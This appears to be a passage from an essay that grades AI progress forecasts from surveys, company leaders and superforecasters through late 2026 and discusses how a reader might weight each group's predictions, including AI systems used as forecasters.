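The benchmark forecasts were good, and two were almost exactly right, but the survey's timing helped. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, AI Digest's own mid-survey check, reports that the median forecast from people who answered before this jump had already been exceeded by the end of 2024. The final median of 40% combines these forecasts with much higher ones from people who had seen o3's score.

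The revenue forecast was too low by about half. The organisers had given participants an out-of-date figure for OpenAI, which put the three companies' revenue at the end of 2024 at $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. With the correct figure and the same expected growth rate, participants would have forecast about $22 billion, so the wrong baseline explains roughly two-fifths of the miss. The rest arose because many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold.

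The participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many hadn't expected AI to give much practical help to people with only basic training. But they expected the public to become concerned about technology much faster than it did. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

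The participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but they were not more accurate. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. It is therefore hard to treat a year of accurate benchmark forecasts as evidence that someone is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

### Grading the company leaders

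Company leaders seldom say what would make their predictions wrong, so whoever grades the predictions has to decide. The table lists their main predictions that include a date.

| Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly right |
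| Hassabis, early 2025: a solution to a Millennium Prize problem might be a year and a half away | About mid-2026 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI equals Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, May 2025: unemployment could reach 10–20% | Mid-2030 | Not yet due |
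| Amodei, January 2026: AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work | January 2027 | Not yet due |

Amodei's most disputed prediction is about code. Speaking to the Council on Foreign Relations, he predicted that in three to six months AI would write 90% of code, and that within twelve it might write essentially all of it. Six months later, Mowshowitz estimated in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* that AI was generating about 40% of all code, and 20–25% of the code that went into production. By that estimate, Amodei's six-month prediction was much too high.

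On a kinder reading, Amodei meant only Anthropic's own code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested this version about seven months after he spoke and concluded that it probably wasn't true either. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts with verdicts, calls the claim false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is a poor measure. A commenter there questions whether Amodei meant anything other than lines.

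In January 2026 he made a more ambitious prediction. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* quotes him as saying that AI might be 6 to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all of what software engineers do end-to-end". In October, OpenAI's agents were finishing slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, so AI looks very unlikely to do "all" of that work by January 2027, when the 12 months end. Even if it doesn't, his prediction wouldn't strictly be wrong, because he said "might" and "maybe".

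Altman also hedged when he wrote that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". Companies did start using agents that year, but few could show that their output had changed much. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives the prediction four out of ten, while AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it a miss. Both grades are defensible, since half the prediction came true.

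Musk's forecast is the easiest to grade. Asked in May 2024 how long AGI would take, he answered "Next year", according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). At the end of 2025, the best model in METR's tests completed software tasks that take people about five hours only half the time, and many human engineers could do better.

Hassabis came closest. The year and a half he gave ended around the middle of 2026, and a solution came a couple of months later. A strict grader could still call his forecast a miss, because he was talking about his own company and a rival produced the solution. But as a forecast of what AI would be able to do, it was far better than the median forecast of any survey group.

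The period covered by Amodei's warning about unemployment doesn't end for more than three years. He said only what "could" happen, so the warning would be hard to prove wrong even if the unemployment he described never occurred.

Anthropic's forecast of Nobel-level AI is nearly due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the date as "late 2026 or early 2027" and expresses scepticism about it. AI has arguably reached this level in mathematics, but the forecast covers most disciplines, including biology and engineering.

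### Late or wrong?

By September 2026, the website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the eleven predictions on its list. Only one had come true, a forecast of Olympiad gold by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who doesn't run an AI company. These results are weak evidence that company leaders forecast badly, because the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and only three of the five came from leaders.

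The verdict on the remaining miss depends heavily on how it was graded. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that within five years AI would read scans better than radiologists, and that hospitals should stop training them. The site marks him wrong because the number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is good evidence against his advice on training, but it doesn't measure how well AI reads scans, which was the other half of his claim.

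Hit-or-miss grading also treats a prediction that comes true a month late the same as one that never comes true. Measuring the delay is more useful, and it makes the leaders look better. Todd finds that when leaders promised something within six months, anyone who expected it in six to 18 months instead would have done pretty well over the past year and a half. He considers this a small error, but it isn't small for someone who planned around a six-month promise that took 18 months.

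In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their *AI 2027* scenario by speed. A score of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. In February they put the overall pace at about 0.65, which they later raised to about 0.75. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated 0.7 to 0.9. Something the scenario expected after a year would take eighteen and a half months at a pace of 0.65 and just over thirteen months at 0.9.

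The scenario's valuation forecast shows how different the two methods are. The scenario has AI companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, so a hit-or-miss grader would mark the forecast wrong. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%.

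The pace figure depends on several choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within categories first, but across all the individual predictions the mean was 0.75 and the median 0.84. They had also published a graph of the METR time horizon with an error in it. Progress was 0.66 of the pace on that graph, but 1.04 of the pace in a central run of the model they had meant to show. They also graded their own predictions, though they published the full list with the results.

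A bigger problem with measuring delay is that nobody knows how long a delay is until it ends. An average over predictions that have come true leaves out those that haven't yet, which are the worst. In April 2024, Musk gave his prediction about 20 months to come true. By December 2026, 32 months had passed, so the delay factor is already 1.6, and it rises every month. He will have been too fast by a factor of roughly two if AI passes his test next year, and almost ten if it takes until 2040.

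### Has AI caught up with superforecasters?

Forecasters have also predicted when AI would match them at forecasting. On a podcast in 2025, Nate Silver said it would take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. LEAP's groups gave dates in between, from 2028 for superforecasters to 2033 for the public.

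AI was already improving quickly at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several comparisons, reports that the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd on ForecastBench in about a year as AI systems moved ahead. In July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) announced that AI had reached the level of the best human forecasters, based partly on companies' claims that their systems were making large profits on prediction markets.

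The Forecasting Research Institute then checked its own results and found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, meaning only that the data can't rule out a tie. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute warned that the comparison gets less reliable as the human forecasts, made in 2024, get older.

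Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although in their normal work they revise often and do better in teams. It added that the AI systems may be copying market prices, which would let them score well without any judgement of their own. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts were almost perfectly correlated (0.994) with the market prices it was shown.

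Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rates, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low nineties and the AI was below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters were the most accurate, though one meeting proves little about skill.

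Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Each season, ten of its professional forecasters answer new questions alongside AI systems, and their combined answers compete with those of the ten best bots. Good Judgment wrote that the professionals had been winning "by a large margin". That was true until mid-2025, but the gap had nearly vanished by the time Good Judgment wrote this. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. A gap of 0.26 points would not be surprising if the two teams were equally good.

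The best individual forecasters in the summer contest were still people, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. De Neufville reports that in a separate Metaculus tournament open to everyone, a bot was in first place in late August and AI held five of the top ten positions.

The best AI systems therefore seem to have roughly caught up on short-term questions with plenty of data. Cowen's forecast was good, while Silver's was far too slow and most of the LEAP panel was too slow as well. There is little evidence beyond such questions. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to test it on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect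 new superforecaster answers in the autumn of 2026, which should at least address the complaint about the old ones.

### Which questions settle first

Early results make forecasters look more cautious than they were. Suppose an expert forecasts that a score will reach 75% by the end of 2030. If AI reaches 94% in 2026, the forecast was clearly too low, but if progress stalls at 40%, nobody can be sure it was too high until 2031. LEAP has many long-range questions like this, so its first clear errors were likely to be underestimates. Forecasts with short deadlines don't have this bias, but they were often too low as well, so it can't explain all the underestimates.

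Which forecasters look most accurate depends at least as much on what they were predicting as on the date. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The same forecasters overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, the economic measures. Judging forecasts by benchmarks will favour whoever expects the fastest progress, while judging them by economic growth and unemployment, which have stayed fairly ordinary, would so far favour the economists.

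The questions still open cover more of these slower subjects. The XPT questions due in 2030 include the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of US output from software and information services.

Driverless cars will provide an earlier test. The median LEAP expert forecast that they would provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, which would require their share to triple every year from late 2024. Mayland forecast 2.2%, which would require it to double every year, because he expected local regulations and the difficulty of expanding from city to city to slow the companies down. If he is right, the experts will have overestimated driverless cars' share by a factor of about three, while underestimating AI's mathematical ability over the same period.

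## How much weight to give each group

AI company leaders and technical experts deserve the most weight on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, and economists and superforecasters deserve the most on how it will affect the economy. No group has earned much trust on outcomes decades away. The groups' track records support this division, but they are only one kind of evidence and are easy to misread.

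### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how somebody without specialist knowledge can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. Such a person can't check the experts against their own opinions on the subject, because they have none that they trust. Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
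- how many other experts agree with each side
- what other experts think of the two, including any formal credentials
- interests and biases that could distort their answers
- their track records

An outsider usually can't check the arguments about AI directly. Whether success at programming will carry over to running a hospital ward depends on technical facts that specialists dispute. But Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and her opponent keeps failing to answer hers, she probably knows more. On AI, this test doesn't clearly favour anyone. In the dispute about explosive growth, for example, each side has an answer to the other's main objection. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, since a good debater can give them without it. Company leaders are some of the most practised speakers in this debate, so their fluency should count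 for little.

Counting heads is risky when people get their opinions from one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word, even if he is usually right. In general, when expert X believes a claim, expert Y's agreement is extra evidence only if

P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

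Y can meet this condition without working alone, for example by reading X's reasons, looking for flaws he missed and finding none. A small group of experts who think independently can outweigh a large group who don't.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project and Sentinel both brought their forecast dates forward after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. They may have examined METR's reasoning carefully, but neither could see the evidence that Anthropic had redacted, so if METR misread it, they repeated the mistake. Their agreement with METR therefore deserves much less weight than two new investigations would.

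Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have learned what those experts consider important. A prize for research on neural networks shows that other researchers admired the work, but it is little evidence that the winner can forecast unemployment well. Superforecasters, by contrast, earn their title by forecasting accurately, though mostly on political questions.

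Outsiders can often find out whether an expert has a stake in the conclusion, and this can matter a lot. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the papers sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect. If most economists had learned from the same textbooks that growth rates barely change, their agreement would look like strong evidence but would add little to the evidence in the textbooks.

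Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because people can check predictions they couldn't have made themselves. Few people can calculate whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Most people couldn't have judged in 2022 whether AI would soon win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, but anyone can look up the result now. Once an expert has been right several times, their opinion of other experts becomes useful too.

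A track record is most convincing when it would be hard to achieve by luck. A doctor who picks the right drug out of thousands is less likely to have been lucky than a forecaster who gets one yes-or-no question right. Demis Hassabis forecast that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem and roughly when, which is harder to get right by luck than a bare "yes". But it was a single forecast, and he gave no probability.

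### Learning from a record

Outsiders may also need some expertise to interpret a record once they have it. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters gave probabilities for four AI results that have since occurred: three benchmark scores and the Olympiad gold medal. On the figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' probabilities were 2.30, 3.47, 2.16 and 3.74 times as high as the superforecasters'. These are likelihood ratios, so if the results were independent we could multiply them:

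2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

Someone who at first thought the two groups' views of AI progress were equally likely to be right should then favour the experts' view by 65 to 1, a probability of more than 98%.

But the results weren't independent, because all of them came from the same improvement in language models. If we count them as one surprise of typical size, the ratio drops from 65 to its fourth root, about 2.8, and the probability drops to 74%. The right ratio is between 65 and 2.8, probably much closer to 2.8. This is still a modest reason to prefer the experts.

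The calculation also doesn't show that the experts forecast well. By the same method, again assuming independence, a forecaster who had given each result a 50% chance would beat the experts by about 31 to 1 and the superforecasters by about 2,000 to 1.

The evidence favours AI specialists over superforecasters on how fast AI improves at tests, but we shouldn't conclude much more from it. It doesn't show that specialists generally forecast better, since the climate specialists did worse than superforecasters on their own field's technology.

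### A forecast from somebody with a stake

Company leaders rarely give probabilities, so we can't score them the same way. We can still ask how much one of their statements should change someone's mind. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and then hears a company leader say that it will. If the claim is true, the leader would say so with probability 0.9, because he would have seen good evidence for it. If it is false, he would still say so with probability 0.6, because he is an optimist with investors to please. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new probability is

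(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

If an AI company leader would expect AGI whatever the evidence showed, their forecast is as uninformative as a sales pitch, even if they sincerely believe it.

The result depends heavily on the 0.6. If the leader would make a false forecast of this kind only 30% of the time, the reader's estimate should rise to 43%. If he would make it 90% of the time, the estimate should stay at 20%. Two people can therefore watch the same interview and reasonably draw different conclusions because one trusts the speaker more.

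If four leaders say the same thing and each reached that view independently, the reader should go from 20% to 56%. If they are all responding to the same trend and the same investors, the reader should stay much closer to 27%.

A surprising statement is more informative. With the original numbers, the leader would have a 0.1 probability of not forecasting AGI if it was coming and 0.4 if it wasn't. If an interviewer asked him directly and he declined to predict it, the reader's estimate should drop from 20% to about 6%. Google DeepMind's report that AI had not significantly sped up its research deserves some extra weight for a similar reason, since one might expect an AI company to boast. But a company may also want to avoid alarming regulators, so outsiders can't always tell which statements go against its interests.

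### Why the groups don't settle it themselves

In theory, the groups should arrive at a shared answer by reasoning about one another in this way. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people update rationally from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

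*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) gives the example of two people who see a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevrolet. Each could be mistaken, so each should treat the other's impression as evidence. If Mary has better eyesight, both should give her impression more weight. Their estimates should converge as they keep exchanging them.

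Suppose Mary tells John her estimate. If John used everything he learned from her, she couldn't predict whether his next estimate would be higher or lower than hers. In the debate about AI, such predictions are easy. Elon Musk's next predicted date for superhuman AI will almost certainly be earlier than the median LEAP expert's date for AGI, even if he sees the LEAP results first.

Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't apply here because the groups don't share prior probabilities. One forecaster starts from the history of overpromised technologies and another from AI's own recent trend, and they can begin as far apart as 5% and 90%. The groups also don't know one another's probabilities, since company leaders have published few, and many outsiders don't trust the leaders to say what they think.

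Small departures from Aumann's assumptions wouldn't justify such large disagreements. Cowen and Hanson explain that similar results hold for people who make mistakes or can't fully trust each other, because a small chance that the other person is dishonest justifies only a small difference of opinion. They find that the assumption of shared priors matters much more.

Two rational people can disagree even if they have the same prior and know each other's current probabilities, as Lederman shows with examples in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. This can happen if they don't know that they have the same prior, or if they can't be certain that the other person updates correctly. Two scientists with the same training could easily be in this position.

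Cowen and Hanson suspect that most disagreements arise because people assume they reason better than others. In a survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. A reader who has never published a forecast has an advantage here, because it is easier to compare opinions fairly when none of them is your own.

### Combining two forecasts

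In the pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The obvious way to combine these forecasts is to average them, which gives 14%.

Another method is to average the log-odds. For two forecasts, this means converting the probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds together and taking the square root:

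√(0.25 × 0.087) ≈ 0.147

Odds of 0.147 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 13%. The choice of method makes little difference here because the two forecasts are fairly close.

The choice of averaging method matters a great deal when one forecast is tiny. In the same study, the median forecasts for extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, were roughly 18% in one group and 0.5% among superforecasters. The ordinary average of these is about 9%, but the log-odds method gives about 3%. If the superforecasters had answered 0.005% instead, the ordinary average would still have been about 9%, while the log-odds figure would have fallen to about 0.3%.

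Averaging log-odds gives very small probabilities a lot of influence on the result. This is right if the people who give them have strong reasons, but people are often bad at choosing between very small numbers. In the survey where changing the answer format moved the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from 5% to 1 in 15 million, the log-odds average would also have changed drastically. The ordinary average is probably safer for questions of this kind.

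Readers can also give the groups unequal weights, though this often changes the result less than they might expect. On the question about AI progress, giving the experts three-quarters of the weight raises the ordinary average from 14% to 17%.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

Weighting people by their track records makes sense only if people who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on another. The best test of this for long-range forecasts is the XPT, in which short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views about the risks up to 2100.

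Noise in the scores could be hiding a real link, because luck affects anyone's results on 38 questions. Suppose, for illustration, that only a tenth of the variation in scores came from real skill, and that skill had a correlation of 0.4 with low estimates of risk. The correlation between the *scores* and the estimates would be only

0.4 × √0.1 ≈ 0.13

With 169 participants, that is too small to distinguish from zero.

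The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will help a little by showing who forecasts well over about eight years, but the forecasts for 2100 will still have 70 years to run.

Someone who forecasts one subject well may also forecast another badly, even over the same period. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which described how AI might develop up to 2026. Kokotajlo's technical forecasts were mostly correct, but most of his forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture were wrong. On the technical side, he expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then to act as agents. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use around 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which Nardo counts as correct.

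Nardo explains this by how people with good technical records made their forecasts. They took steady trends on a graph seriously, even when the result sounded like science fiction. Politics seldom provides such trends, and extending one can give the wrong answer. The review covers only one scenario, but it fits the broader pattern that the people who best predicted AI benchmark results have no comparable record of predicting AI's social effects.

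### Deferring to one group, or averaging everyone

Some people would simply follow the superforecasters instead of weighing the groups against each other. Superforecasters are the only group selected for accuracy, and they have relatively little to gain from a particular answer. In the XPT, they were about as accurate as the specialists on the settled questions overall.

AI may be the subject where this rule works worst. Alexander calls the field "a forecasting anomaly" because the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He writes that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. One such miss is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Todd describes many misses over the past 18 months, mostly in the same direction.

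Todd's results are better support for deferring to the people closest to the work, because the company leaders' forecasts were only slightly too bold. But people who always expect fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast. The leaders are also close to only one kind of work. They know how their models are improving, but a hospital manager is much closer to the decision to use them.

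A third option is to average everyone's forecasts, which doesn't require deciding who is right. This works well when people's mistakes go in different directions and cancel out, which is probably why the XPT's median forecast beat a typical participant's. But averaging can't correct a mistake that most people share, and most groups underestimated AI's recent progress.

Averaging everyone's forecasts could also mean weighting either groups or individuals equally. The LEAP medians for when AI will manage eight-hour software tasks are 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Weighting these three groups equally gives an average of about 2032. Weighting each of the roughly 1,800 participants equally, as if they had all answered with their group's median, gives about 2035 because most of them are members of the public. The handful of company leaders would have almost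 no influence on an average weighted by individual.

### Weights by type of question

It makes more sense to change the weights to suit the question. The figures in this table are rough judgements based on the groups' records, knowledge and interests, and a reasonable person could move most of them by ten points or more.

| Type of question | Company leaders | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Public | Main reasons |
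|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's AI abilities | 30% | 40% | 25% | 5% | Leaders see unreleased models, and AI specialists have done better than superforecasters on benchmarks |
| Adoption and revenue | 15% | 30% | 40% | 15% | Published figures and trends suit superforecasters, and workers know their own workplaces |
| Economy-wide effects over about ten years | 5% | 55%, mostly economists | 35% | 5% | Inside information about AI models is little help in predicting how the economy will respond |
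| Outcomes decades away | 20% | 35% | 35% | 10% | No group has a relevant record |

Extending the current trend is a good starting point for forecasting next year's abilities, since even the XPT's median forecasts did no better. The benchmark forecasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggest that people who follow AI closely can also do well over a single year. Anyone using a leader's forecast should first lengthen its deadline, for example by treating "six months" as a year. A reader who has already lowered a leader's probability to allow for his interests should not also give him a very low weight, because that would count the same doubt twice.

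On many questions about abilities, the exact weights will hardly matter. For example, applying the first row's weights for experts and superforecasters to the chance that AI progress triples in speed gives 15%, almost the same as the unweighted average.

Weights are harder to set for adoption and revenue. Superforecasters get a large share more for their general skill with published statistics than for their record on AI, since they underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2026. Company leaders know their own sales before anybody else does, so they deserve far more than 15% of the weight on next quarter's revenue, but they know less about the firms that decided not to buy. Superforecasters' 2030 forecast for driverless taxis is less than half the experts', so the 2027 figures will be a good test of whether superforecasters deserve the most weight here.

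For effects on the economy, it helps to split the question in two and use different weights for each part. A reader can rely mainly on technical experts and company leaders for the chance of rapid AI progress, and on economists for what would happen to growth if it occurred. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance. Suppose a reader who listens more to the AI companies puts it at 40%, an invented figure. The economists expected growth of 3.3% in 2030 after rapid progress, and their other answers imply about 2.3% otherwise, so the reader's forecast is

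0.4 × 3.3 + 0.6 × 2.3 ≈ 2.7%

The economists' own figure was 2.5%. Nearly tripling the chance of rapid progress therefore adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the growth forecast, if the reader accepts the economists' view of what rapid progress would do. Economists have never observed an economy in which AI can replace most workers, so a reader who expects one has good reason not to accept their view, and the 55% is too high for that reader.

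The weights for distant outcomes are closer to equal because there is so little evidence to separate the groups, but the choice of weights still matters. The experts' answers imply a roughly 20% chance that AGI will exist by 2039. Suppose the other panel groups agree, and that the company leaders would say 95%, which is a guess. The combined forecast is then 35% if the leaders get a 20% weight, and 24% if they get a 5% weight. The leaders' weight has a large effect on the forecast, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Any single figure for the distant future is therefore best treated as the middle of a very wide range.

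### AI systems as another source

Readers may soon be able to get forecasts from an AI system instead of a team of superforecasters, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The AI systems that have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-term questions are mostly specialised, but Alexander wrote in November 2026 that general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT were only about six months behind them.

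A forecast can be accurate without adding information. On some questions, ForecastBench shows the AI systems a price from a prediction market. *The Copier Line*, a critique of the test, reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that copies the price could be as accurate as the market and still be no use to someone who has already looked it up.

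Good Judgment also complains about the questions. One asked whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, whereas the company's clients ask about new risks with little data. The most important questions about AI look more like the clients' questions.

AI systems also seem to underestimate AI progress, as superforecasters do. According to Alexander, both have done so every year. Adding the AI systems' forecasts to the superforecasters' would therefore repeat this error more than correct it.

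AI systems have also been weaker on conditional questions, such as how fast the economy would grow if AI progress were rapid. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but expected them to improve gradually.

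If that improvement comes, AI systems could make more forecasts than any human panel has time for. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and an AI system could forecast the outcome of each combination. This might help to separate causes from correlations. For example, forecasters might expect higher unemployment if a government restricts AI, either because they think the restrictions would destroy jobs or because they think governments are more likely to restrict AI once jobs are disappearing. The institute is testing whether AI systems can tell such cases apart in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

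For now, it seems reasonable to give AI systems part of the superforecasters' weight on questions about adoption and revenue, where figures are published and the answers are known within a year or two. Giving AI systems a separate weight on questions about AI progress would mostly count the same opinions twice, and their skill on questions about the 2040s is as untested as everyone else's.
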